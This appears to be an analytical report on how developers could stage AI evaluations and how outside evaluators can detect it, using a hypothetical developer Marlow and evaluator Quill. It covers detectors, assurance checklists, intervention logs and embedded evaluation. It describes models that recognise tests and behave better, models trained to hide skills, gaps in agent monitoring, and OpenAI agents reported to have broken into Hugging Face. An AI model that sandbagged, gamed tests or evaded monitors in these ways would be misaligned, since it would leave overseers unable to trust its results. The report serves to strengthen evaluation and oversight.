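Hidden layers are the stages of calculation between the question and the answer. The first layer is closest to the question, so it probably keeps details that later layers discard.

Once the detector had access to internal values, adding questions improved it up to about 100 per classifier, and using a bigger detector rarely made much difference. For this task, more data and computing power couldn't replace that access.

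The gains add up to an average AUROC of about 0.69, which is still poor. If the detector's suspicion scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, and it wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest answers, the share of altered answers it catches is

$$1-\Phi\bigl(1.645-\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.69)\bigr)\approx 0.17$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On PatchTest with six spoiled answers, such a detector would flag about one spoiled answer and 15 honest ones. The average includes detectors with very little data, so the best ones did better than this.

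More data made up for limited access more easily in a second task, where detectors had to recognise when a language model was lying. Across four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, detectors reached an AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the hidden layers, close to the 0.92 they reached with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. However, even detectors with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they hadn't seen in training. In a third task, estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, asking more questions usually helped more than deeper access did, because the answers already contained the information needed for the estimate.

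The manipulation experiment supports giving evaluators deeper access, but it covers only one kind of staging. The simulated developer returned genuine internal values for the wrong question, and the detector looked for that mismatch. If Marlow had trained its model to fail, the internal values would match the question and the detector would have no mismatch to find. Goyal and colleagues also had honest responses from a thousand similar classifiers to learn from, but Quill has no collection of honest models similar to Marlow 4.

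### Why a short test favours the developer

Charnock and colleagues describe evaluation periods ranging from no access before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 working days, though they found no leading developer that appeared to have given evaluators that long. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In a company survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, answers about the longest period of continuous access included "more than two weeks" and "more than three weeks".

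According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers now get days instead of weeks. They often share a single endpoint with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit.

A hurried evaluator has to use public benchmarks and tools it already has, because designing new tests takes too long. That makes the test easier to predict, and Marlow may have had months to prepare for it. Quill also needs time to investigate anything odd.

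METR's two-week evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 shows how delays can use up an evaluator's time. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November, sent OpenAI a list of written questions on the 5th, and received another checkpoint on the 7th. OpenAI answered the most important questions on the 10th and told METR on the 11th that the second checkpoint was the final one. On the 12th, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run its tests again. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on the 14th. A dishonest developer could cause the same delays on purpose, though nothing suggests that OpenAI did.

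The number of times an evaluator can follow up on a suspicion is roughly

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{T-s}{c}\right\rfloor$$

where $T$ is the length of the evaluation, $s$ is the time for setting up and doing the first run, $c$ is the time for one question, the reply and a new run, and the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose $s$ is four working days and $c$ is five, with three of those days spent waiting for the reply, about as long as METR waited. Quill can't follow up at all in a five-day evaluation. It can do so once in ten days and three times in 20. If Marlow takes eight days to reply instead of three, even the 20-day evaluation allows only one follow-up. Quill could protect itself with a contract that extends the deadline by a day for every day it spends waiting.

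Since Marlow may change the model during a longer evaluation, Quill should save a few days at the end to repeat part of the test on the final checkpoint.

### What the rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers that sign it can meet their duties under the AI Act. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code requires signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, and treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators should also get the system prompt, training data, test sets and earlier results when the risk and the method call for it. For monitoring after release, signatories must provide the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with their reasoning.

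The Code doesn't list exactly what counts as appropriate access. It refers to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, which Charnock and colleagues translate into three levels:

| Standard in the Code | Access to the model | Information | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Black-box | Minimal | At least 20 |
| State of the art | Grey-box | Substantial | At least 20 |
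| More innovative | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 |

They accept that people can read the Code differently. On their reading, a one-week evaluation falls short of even the lowest level.

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the European Commission a power that Quill doesn't have. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission could therefore get deeper access than Quill, but its request has to state a purpose and a deadline, so Marlow would still know the test was coming and have time to prepare.

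In the United States, Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. How well they guard against staging will depend on whether auditors can test the model and see the records behind the developer's documents. Until such duties apply, developers mostly decide what outsiders see, even after a serious incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the outside investigators couldn't query the main model involved, as Goyal and colleagues point out.

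### The case for deeper access

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues for deeper access in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI. Its main concern is models that recognise a test and behave better during it. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A model that recognises a test may change its behaviour, so its answers alone can mislead.
2. Its written reasoning may reveal this, but the model can recognise a test without writing that down.
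3. Training can hide a tendency from the model's answers without removing it from the model's internal activity.
4. Evaluators therefore need to see the internal activity as well as the answers and the reasoning.

The third step matters most for staging, because a developer could deliberately train a model to hide a skill. It would take experiments to find out whether a suppressed skill leaves clear traces in the model's internal activity, and Apollo's examples are more about models' awareness and goals than their skills.

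Apollo also wants external evaluators to get access equivalent to what the developer's own staff relied on, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it. This would help Quill, because Marlow would have to share the harness behind its 76 per cent score. But Marlow could avoid the duty by never testing its model thoroughly, or by not disclosing what its staff had used. Apollo tests models for developers before release, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

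### The case against it

The strongest reason for a company to refuse evaluators access is the risk of model theft. A company can't get stolen weights back, and each evaluator that holds a copy gives thieves another target. Access that doesn't include the weights also carries risks. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used log-probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, and other research suggesting that gradients and internal activity could help someone recover parameters. An evaluator could also misuse a version without safeguards, for example to prepare a cyberattack.

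Evaluators attract attackers. METR's *Updates* page reports two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole an API key for public models, and in the second, they systematically probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes no sensitive information leaked in either.

An evaluator that works with several developers could also unintentionally carry one company's trade secrets to another. Developers have to assign staff to supervise access, and a longer evaluation may delay a release. Charnock and colleagues propose temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements, secure reading rooms and one staff member to coordinate the work. They consider grey-box access and substantial information "clearly within reach". They may be right, but they don't estimate the cost or the delay.

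Security measures can also help a developer stage the test. If Marlow records everything Quill opens, Marlow learns which documents Quill finds suspicious and which tasks Quill cares about. A secure enclave could protect both sides, as long as the evaluator's tools work inside it.

The objections to handing over the weights are much stronger than those to the other kinds of access that would help Quill. Some developers have offered log-probabilities and fine-tuning, and Marlow could let Quill read its internal PatchTest results in a locked room. Security concerns don't justify giving an evaluator five days instead of 20, although the commercial cost of a delay might.

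### Written assurances

A developer that won't open its records can still answer written questions about them. METR introduced a list of such questions, which it called an "assurance checklist", for its evaluation of GPT-5. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR said OpenAI's answers increased its confidence that the results weren't misleading. METR also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist as part of a 2025 review of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR published the questions but couldn't publish Anthropic's answers.

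The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report includes a summary of OpenAI's answers. Several of them bear directly on staging:

| OpenAI's assurance, in summary | Staging it would rule out if true | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody artificially suppressed relevant capabilities in the model | A deliberately weakened checkpoint | Which kinds of training count as suppression |
| OpenAI shared all techniques and tools known to improve performance drastically | A harness that hides what the model can do | How large an improvement is drastic |
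| OpenAI knows of no evidence that directly contradicts METR's core results | Much higher scores in internal tests | Who searched, and where |
| The results fit the trend expected from the amount of computing used in training | An unexpectedly strong model that looks ordinary in the test | How OpenAI calculated the trend |

METR says it didn't independently verify these assurances and assumed they were true. It did test some related facts. For example, it tried OpenAI's own Codex harness, which seemed to do worse than METR's. The model's estimated time horizon was less than an hour with Codex, compared with about 2 hours 40 minutes with METR's harness. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. This result makes it less likely that METR's harness was holding the model back, but it doesn't rule out a better harness that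 OpenAI never mentioned.

The published summary also contains no assurance that customers would get the version METR tested. OpenAI had separately told METR which checkpoint was final, and METR had to trust this too.

An honest employee can still give a false assurance. If another team never told Marlow's evaluation team about the 76 per cent, someone on the evaluation team may write that they know of no better result. A dishonest employee can exploit vague wording, for example by arguing that the 18 points Marlow gained from its purpose-built harness aren't a drastic improvement.

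Even so, a checklist is better than no answer, because Marlow must either reveal what it knows or make a specific false statement that a later leak could expose. In the earlier calculation of deterrence, this raises $F$, the penalty for getting caught. It probably doesn't raise the chance of detection much unless somebody checks the answers.

An evaluator needs access to records to check for staging. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. After seeing non-public material, METR concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support this claim. The dispute was about the quality of the argument rather than staging, but it shows that an evaluator with access to unpublished material can reach a conclusion unfavorable to the developer.

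The terms of such access can still keep unfavourable results from the public. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models, raw reasoning and non-public information. They had no right to approve the final report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement. But until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without the public finding out. Companies could also redact details. METR acknowledged that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR depends on good relations with the companies, as Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios: "you have to stay on their good side."

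Quill could make a checklist more useful by asking for facts that it can test against records. Instead of asking whether Marlow knows of contradictory evidence, it could ask for a list of every PatchTest run since 1 March, with the checkpoint, harness and score. Suppose Marlow did 40 runs but leaves the three highest off its list. If Quill can draw ten runs at random from Marlow's computing logs and compare them with the list, the chance that it finds at least one of the missing runs is

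$$1-\frac{30\times29\times28}{40\times39\times38}\approx0.59$$

Drawing 20 runs would raise this to about 88 per cent. Marlow could also delete the three runs from the logs, but it may use those logs to bill its departments and plan its computing, so other staff might notice the gap.

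## Who operates the system during the test

Marlow could give Quill a complete list of its PatchTest runs without saying who operated the system. In many tests, people choose the tasks, write the instructions, correct mistakes and decide when the work is finished, so the score reflects the combined work of the model and those people. An evaluator has to find out whether a hidden human did part of the work, whether the operators were more skilled than the people the claim is about, and whether the developer's staff stepped in when the model got stuck.

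The earlier formula for the gap between a test and a claim can include the operator, $o$:

$$g = S(m,h,b,o) - S(m',h',b',o')$$

Even if the model, harness and budget match the claim exactly, $g$ can be large when Marlow's best engineer runs the test but the claim is about ordinary customers.

### Hidden human operators

At an event near Los Angeles in October 2024, Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots served drinks, played games and chatted with guests. In a video from the event, the voice coming from one robot admitted that a human was assisting it. People familiar with the matter then told Bloomberg that the robots could walk by themselves but that Tesla employees elsewhere had overseen many of their conversations and gestures. Guests could see only the robots, so it took the insiders' account to establish the employees' role.

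The evidence from a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025 was more indirect. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, described a video in which an Optimus robot knocked over some water bottles, raised both hands to its head as if taking off a headset, and fell backwards. The robot wasn't wearing a headset, but people who control robots remotely often do, and the robot copies their movements. The gesture is strong evidence that someone was controlling the robot at that moment, but it doesn't show whether anyone controlled it during the rest of the event.

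Remote control isn't staging if the audience knows about it. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried 1X's household robot Neo in October 2025, the company told her that a person in a virtual-reality headset was operating it. Her readers could judge the robot's hands and balance without mistaking the operator's decisions for the robot's.

An evaluator could test for a remote operator by cutting the robot's wireless connection. A robot that does all its computing on board should keep working. One that stops may have a human operator elsewhere, or it may send its camera images to a model on a distant server, as many robots do. To tell which, the evaluator would have to see who or what is at the other end of the connection, which again requires the developer's cooperation.

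When a model writes text, the speed and volume of its output give some protection against people secretly doing the work. If a programmer needs two hours to repair a PatchTest program, Marlow would need 600 programmers to repair all 300 within an hour. But it would need only 40 to repair the 20 hardest, which could raise the score by up to 6.7 points. Quill should therefore check how long each answer took and be suspicious of long delays on the hardest tasks that the amount of text can't explain.

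### Typical users in military testing

A visible operator can also distort a result, and American law on weapons testing has an explicit rule about this. Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major weapon system can't go beyond low-rate initial production, the first small batches, until it has completed an operational test. Section 139, as reproduced by PolicyRisk, a website that republishes federal law, describes this as a field test under realistic combat conditions to find out whether the equipment is effective and suitable for use "by typical military users".

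The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires testers to use the production version of a system or something representative of it. For hardware, this means the parts, tools and manufacturing processes intended for full production, along with the production software. The instruction also requires trained operators. So a typical user is someone with normal training, and a novice would be as unrepresentative as the manufacturer's test pilot.

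Section 4171 bars the manufacturer's employees from taking part in conducting the test. It makes an exception for work that the Secretary of Defense plans for them to do when the system is in combat, such as maintaining it. A manufacturer that helped develop the system also can't help set the criteria for collecting data and judging performance. Applied to Marlow, the rules would look like this:

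| Rule in military testing | Equivalent for an advertised score |
|---|---|
| Typical users operate the system | Programmers like Marlow's customers run the test |
| The equipment represents what the factory will produce | Quill tests the checkpoint and harness that customers will get |
| The manufacturer's staff do only what they will do in combat | Marlow's engineers help only if customers will get the same help |
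| The manufacturer doesn't set the criteria | Quill decides what counts as a successful repair |
| An independent official approves the test plan in writing | Someone outside Marlow approves the plan before the test |

The exception for planned support makes the rule more sensible than a complete ban. If Marlow sends an engineer to every customer for the first month, an engineer should take part in the test too. But if customers get only a manual, even a ten-minute call from Marlow's engineers during the test gives the operators help that customers won't have.

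### American guidance on testing military AI

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) applies these rules to AI. Testers must evaluate the model together with its surrounding equipment and users. They must examine whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions and notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. They must also assess the instructions users receive. A developer's engineer might pass all these checks because of long experience with the system, while an ordinary soldier might not notice that anything was wrong.

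The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by reward) until testing procedures for them mature, so it doesn't cover a language model like Marlow 4. The general instruction still covers a military system that contains such a model, so the requirement for trained operators and the limit on the manufacturer's staff would apply, but without detailed guidance on how to test the model.

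The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, still listed the instruction and the manual on its page *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* in July 2026, but both may change. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office promised to "reexamine and overhaul" its testing policy and manuals, and to use more data from manufacturers' own tests. Congress's audit office, GAO, has recommended that revised policies require continuing input from the people who will use the equipment.

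In a law of 18 December 2025 (reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*), Congress also created an alternative pathway that exempts programmes from the operational test. The pathway covers programmes that the Secretary designates and new programmes "relating to software and covered hardware". Read literally, this would include many new AI systems. Section 4171's ban on the manufacturer's employees applies only to the test that the section requires, so it would seem not to cover exempt programmes. The department's instruction contains a similar limit, but the department can change that without Congress.

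Under the new pathway, the testing office keeps access to all raw data and makes an independent evaluation, but it can't require a particular test plan or approve the plan beforehand. Manufacturers' data also count, with independent validation "if needed". There is a case for this, since a weapon's software may change every few weeks and one large test would soon be out of date. But the office can learn from the raw data who operated the system only if someone recorded it.

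### Novices in a biology laboratory

The right operators for a weapon test are fairly obvious because the army knows who will use the weapon. But an evaluator testing whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon has to choose which population to worry about.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models or with the internet alone. The participants carried out real laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (about five people) in the internet group.

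The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent threshold (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues concluded that mid-2025 models didn't substantially increase the number of novices who completed the whole procedure, but may have helped modestly with parts of it.

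So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. By the sample-size formula used earlier for comparing two endpoints, it would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 per cent completion rate. The models are also more than a year old, so the result can't show what today's models would do for the same people.

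The choice of novices matters even more for which conclusions the trial can support. Suppose that 5 per cent of novices and 75 per cent of trained virologists can complete a procedure without Marlow 4, and that 20 and 80 per cent can with it. The model raises the virologists' success rate by only 5 points, against 15 for the novices. A test with virologists alone would make the model look highly capable if judged by their final score, but almost useless as an assistant if judged by their improvement. Testing only novices would measure their improvement correctly but would not show that 80 per cent of virologists can complete the procedure with the model.

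Operators also differ in their skill with AI. A biology novice who uses chatbots every day may know when to ask again, upload a photograph or check one model's answer against another's. Someone without that experience may accept a bad answer and fail. If Marlow wants to claim that its model is safe in the hands of novices, it should recruit people who are new to biology but not necessarily new to AI. Many of the novices it has to worry about will have used such models for years.

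### OpenAI's figure for human intervention

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of having an "automated research intern". Fortune (2026) pointed out that the company had reached this goal by its own metrics. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

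OpenAI also disclosed how often people intervened. It sorted its researchers' requests to coding agents by how long each task would take a human, and used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI wrote that its agents "still require significant human steering to be successful", especially on complex tasks.

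The disclosure is consistent with the announcement, because a system that works under human direction can receive human help. It would contradict a claim that the agents usually complete such tasks alone. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a figure that makes its achievement look smaller. The figure would be more useful if other developers published theirs.

However, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and it reported interventions for the tasks that succeeded, so readers can't tell how often people tried to help and the agent failed anyway. Its written account doesn't distinguish a one-word approval from a rewritten program. The researchers also chose which tasks to hand over. If they gave the agents only work they expected to go well, the success rate would be higher than for research tasks in general.

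The operators were also unusual. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. These researchers work for the company that built the agents and can presumably ask the people who trained the agents for advice. Their success rate is good evidence about research at OpenAI, which is the subject of the post, but a small university group with the same model and a much smaller budget shouldn't expect the same results.

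### One success rate, two different claims

Suppose Quill watches two teams use Marlow 4 on the same 40 programming tasks. Each task would take a skilled programmer six hours without AI. Each team finishes 30, a success rate of 75 per cent.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 30 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Completed without intervention | 27 | 9 |
| Interventions across all 40 tasks | 4 | 120 |
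| Average length of an intervention | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Total time spent on interventions | 1 hour | 60 hours |
| Intervention time per completed task | 2 minutes | 2 hours |

Let $s$ be the success rate and $v$ the share of successes that involved an intervention. If interventions never do any harm, the rate $u$ at which the model would have succeeded alone lies between two limits:

$$s(1-v) \le u \le s$$

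$u$ is at its lower limit if every task with an intervention would have failed without it, and at its upper limit if no intervention was necessary. It is between 67.5 and 75 per cent for Team A, and between 22.5 and 75 per cent for Team B.

Team A's result supports the claim that Marlow 4 can do most of this work unattended. Team B's result supports only the claim that using Marlow 4 saves labour. Team B's members spent two hours on interventions for each completed task, compared with the six hours a programmer would need. The saving is less than four hours because they also had to write the instructions and check the finished work.

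Quill could narrow Team B's range by rerunning the tasks without human help. If the model then completed 14 of the 40, the best estimate of its unaided success rate would be 35 per cent. Human help would account for more than half of the 75 per cent success rate that Marlow might otherwise attribute to its model.

### What an intervention log should record

A bare count treats every intervention alike. Clicking "allow" when the agent asks to install a program gives it no new information, while pointing to the faulty line may solve the whole task. A useful log would record:

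- who intervened, whom they work for, and whether they already knew the solution
- when they intervened and how long it took
- whether the model asked for help or the person stepped in unprompted
- the exact words, edits or commands, and what the person could see at that point
- whether the person gave permission, repaired the equipment, clarified the task, offered a hint or did a step themselves
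- what happened next, including any attempts that the person stopped, restarted or threw away

Discarding attempts is a form of human intervention that is easy to overlook. An engineer who starts the same task four times and keeps the best result has chosen the answer, even without typing a hint.

The military rules are a good model for keeping the log. Under Instruction 5000.98, the person leading the test must record and sign any change made to the approved plan after testing begins, and records of departures from the plan stay with the data. If required data are missing, the test isn't complete unless the testing office waives the requirement. Quill could apply the same principle by not counting a task as unaided when part of its log is missing.

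Software agents allow a more exact check than soldiers do, because a computer can save the state of the work just before each intervention. Suppose an engineer tells Marlow 4 to look at the date format, and the model then repairs the program. Quill could restore the saved state and let the model continue ten times with the hint and ten times without it. The hint was probably decisive if the model succeeds nine times with it and twice without it, but unnecessary if the model succeeds nine times either way. This takes 20 extra runs per intervention, so Quill would have to test a random sample of Team B's 120 interventions.

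### When the developer keeps the log

The log's weakness is that the people who fill it in usually work for the developer. An engineer who wants Marlow 4 to look independent can leave out a hint, record it as an equipment repair, or send it through a private chat that the log doesn't cover. OpenAI's intervention figure has the same weakness because the company ran the agents, kept the records and built the classifier.

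Quill can reduce its dependence on Marlow's honesty by supplying the operators itself. They would work on Quill's machines and could reach the model only through a program that records every message. Marlow could still intervene on its own servers, for example by having someone correct an answer before sending it back. Quill would also have to choose operators who resemble Marlow's customers, because professional evaluators are usually much better than average at getting results from a model.

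If Marlow's own staff must operate the system, Quill can record their screens and compare the recordings with the log. The staff may then help the model less than they normally would, which is a risk whenever a developer's staff are observed at work. Less help makes a test of an advertised score stricter than ordinary use, but in a test for dangerous capabilities it could hide what the model and a determined person can do together.

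### When skilled operators are the right choice

The rule about typical users suits claims about ordinary performance. To measure how much damage a skilled attacker could do with Marlow 4, Quill should instead hire experienced hackers, let them learn how the model tends to behave, and allow them to step in as often as they like, since a real attacker would do the same. Team B's 120 interventions would then be part of the capability under test, and the full 75 per cent would count.

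Marlow could stage a low score by restricting these operators, just as it could by choosing a weak harness. It might require "typical users" for the danger test, or forbid hints so the model has to work alone. Either rule would sound rigorous, and the military example could make it look respectable.

Skilled operators make the model's contribution harder to measure because they can succeed without it. If Quill's hackers break into eight of ten practice networks with Marlow 4, Quill needs to know how many they, or equally skilled people, could break into without it. If the answer is seven, the model has added little. If it is two, the model may account for most of their success, but ten networks is a small sample, so Quill should repeat the test on more before settling on a figure.

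## Observing a developer's staff and routines from inside

An embedded evaluator, who works inside a developer's premises or systems for weeks or months, can watch how staff work once they are used to the evaluator's presence. The evaluator can also look for old records that were not written with a test in mind. Marlow's engineers know that Quill will read the intervention log they keep for a test, but they did not expect an evaluator to read what they wrote to each other in March. They might have mentioned the 76 per cent score from the better harness, or joked about the evening someone spent repairing the model's answers by hand.

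### Why a long stay might reveal more than a visit

A company can prepare for a visit by briefing its staff and putting its most careful people in the room, but it would struggle to keep that up for months. Suppose six of Marlow's 200 employees know that Quill's account leads to a special checkpoint. On any working day, each of them has a 1 in 500 chance of giving this away to an evaluator in the building. Over $d$ working days, the chance that somebody does so is

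$$1-0.998^{6d}$$

| Length of stay | Chance that the secret comes out |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 2% |
| 6 days | 7% |
| 6 weeks (30 working days) | 30% |
| 4 months (80 working days) | 62% |

The probabilities are invented, but the lengths match stays that OpenAI planned or allowed in 2026. Old records strengthen the case, because Marlow can't go back and behave differently in March. The whole argument depends on four assumptions, and each of them can fail:

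1. Staff can't keep up a pretence for months. This is plausible for a security rule that people normally ignore and would have to remember every day. It doesn't apply to a special checkpoint on Quill's account, which Marlow can simply leave in place.
2. The evaluator sees the work that matters. Marlow could move that work to another office, or to a team that Quill has no permission to meet.
3. Nobody wrote the old records for an evaluator. Marlow could still delete some of them or choose which to hand over. Once a company has promised to let evaluators in, its staff also know that outsiders may read whatever they write from then on.
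4. The evaluator can find the evidence and publish it. A small team can't read everything a large company writes, and its contract may stop it from reporting what it finds.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives reasons for embedding that apply even when the developer is honest. External evaluators have often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, but a model can do harm while the company is still using it internally. Many risks also depend on company procedures that evaluators can't check by testing the model alone, such as whether monitoring covers every place where a model runs.

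### Two early trials at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders examine its records of the attack. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises; according to Reuters, the original plan was for two. They made three visits, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last, after the researchers had pointed out gaps in the data.

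Nothing suggests that OpenAI held the transcripts back on purpose. But if the researchers had stopped after two days, they would have written their report from incomplete records. Even six days was too little time to read everything. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

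METR and Redwood also ran a pilot of embedded evaluation at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, which CNA reported in October. Each organisation sent one researcher. They worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building, and could see internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. They found several weaknesses in the systems that monitor and restrict OpenAI's own AI agents. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the researchers hadn't verified the fixes.

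The researchers assessed the monitoring system as it existed on and before 21 July, although OpenAI was expanding it during their stay. This cut-off helps against staging because improvements a company makes after the evaluator arrives can't make its earlier routine look better. Marlow could still tidy up before the cut-off if it knew the date in advance, so Quill should choose one that falls before the two began discussing the visit.

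The public learned much less than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. They had no independent right to disclose what it removed, so readers can't tell whether the summary omits anything important. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack was better in this respect because it opened with a statement that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the text noted. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

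### Anthropic's pledge and the terms that followed

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access".

Six days later, Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's work would include testing models and their safeguards, and checking whether models behave as Anthropic intends. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explained that embedded evaluators could observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. They could then verify whether the company was keeping its safety commitments.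 With such access, Quill could check whether Marlow really restricts models that score above 70 per cent on PatchTest.

Anthropic admitted that nobody had yet set standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it, so the companies and the evaluators had to negotiate those terms. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports and said it normally redacts only confidential information.

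By 15 October, Anthropic had agreed to much more open terms with METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material.

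Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. This encouragement may matter as much as access to systems, because employees who aren't sure what they may say will usually say less. The rest of METR can't see the six evaluators' work, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

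Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR, which is in the third of its three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company. A first-tier report that finds nothing wrong is therefore weaker evidence than the same finding from METR, since Anthropic could have stopped a less favourable report.

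### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data

METR had already been working at Anthropic since 12 August, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described this project as separate from the September pledge, but it is the closest thing so far to a published result from a long stay. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. By 29 October they had held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

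METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the figure was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included new, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The two figures are well within each other's margin of error, so the difference is no sign of staging, but it does show what an evaluator gains from seeing unreleased models. If Marlow had a much stronger model in training, Quill could learn about it inside the company but not from tests of Marlow 4.

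Inside evidence can also mislead, even when employees are sincere and aren't trying to impress the evaluator. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered quickly and a gain for each employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative from the published report. They could publish their main conclusions on risk and a table of the important evidence they could and couldn't discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development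 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would increase the danger METR was warning about by showing other developers how to speed up too.

His reason is serious, and it would apply to most of the valuable evidence about a leading developer. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is some improvement, because METR doesn't sell the models, but readers still can't check the result themselves.

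METR also used its access to check a report that Anthropic had published in August on the risks of its models. METR received a private version of the report along with other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had on 15 July was low. But METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Comparing a developer's private records with its public claims is most useful near such a threshold.

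### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it will assess | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
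| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff |
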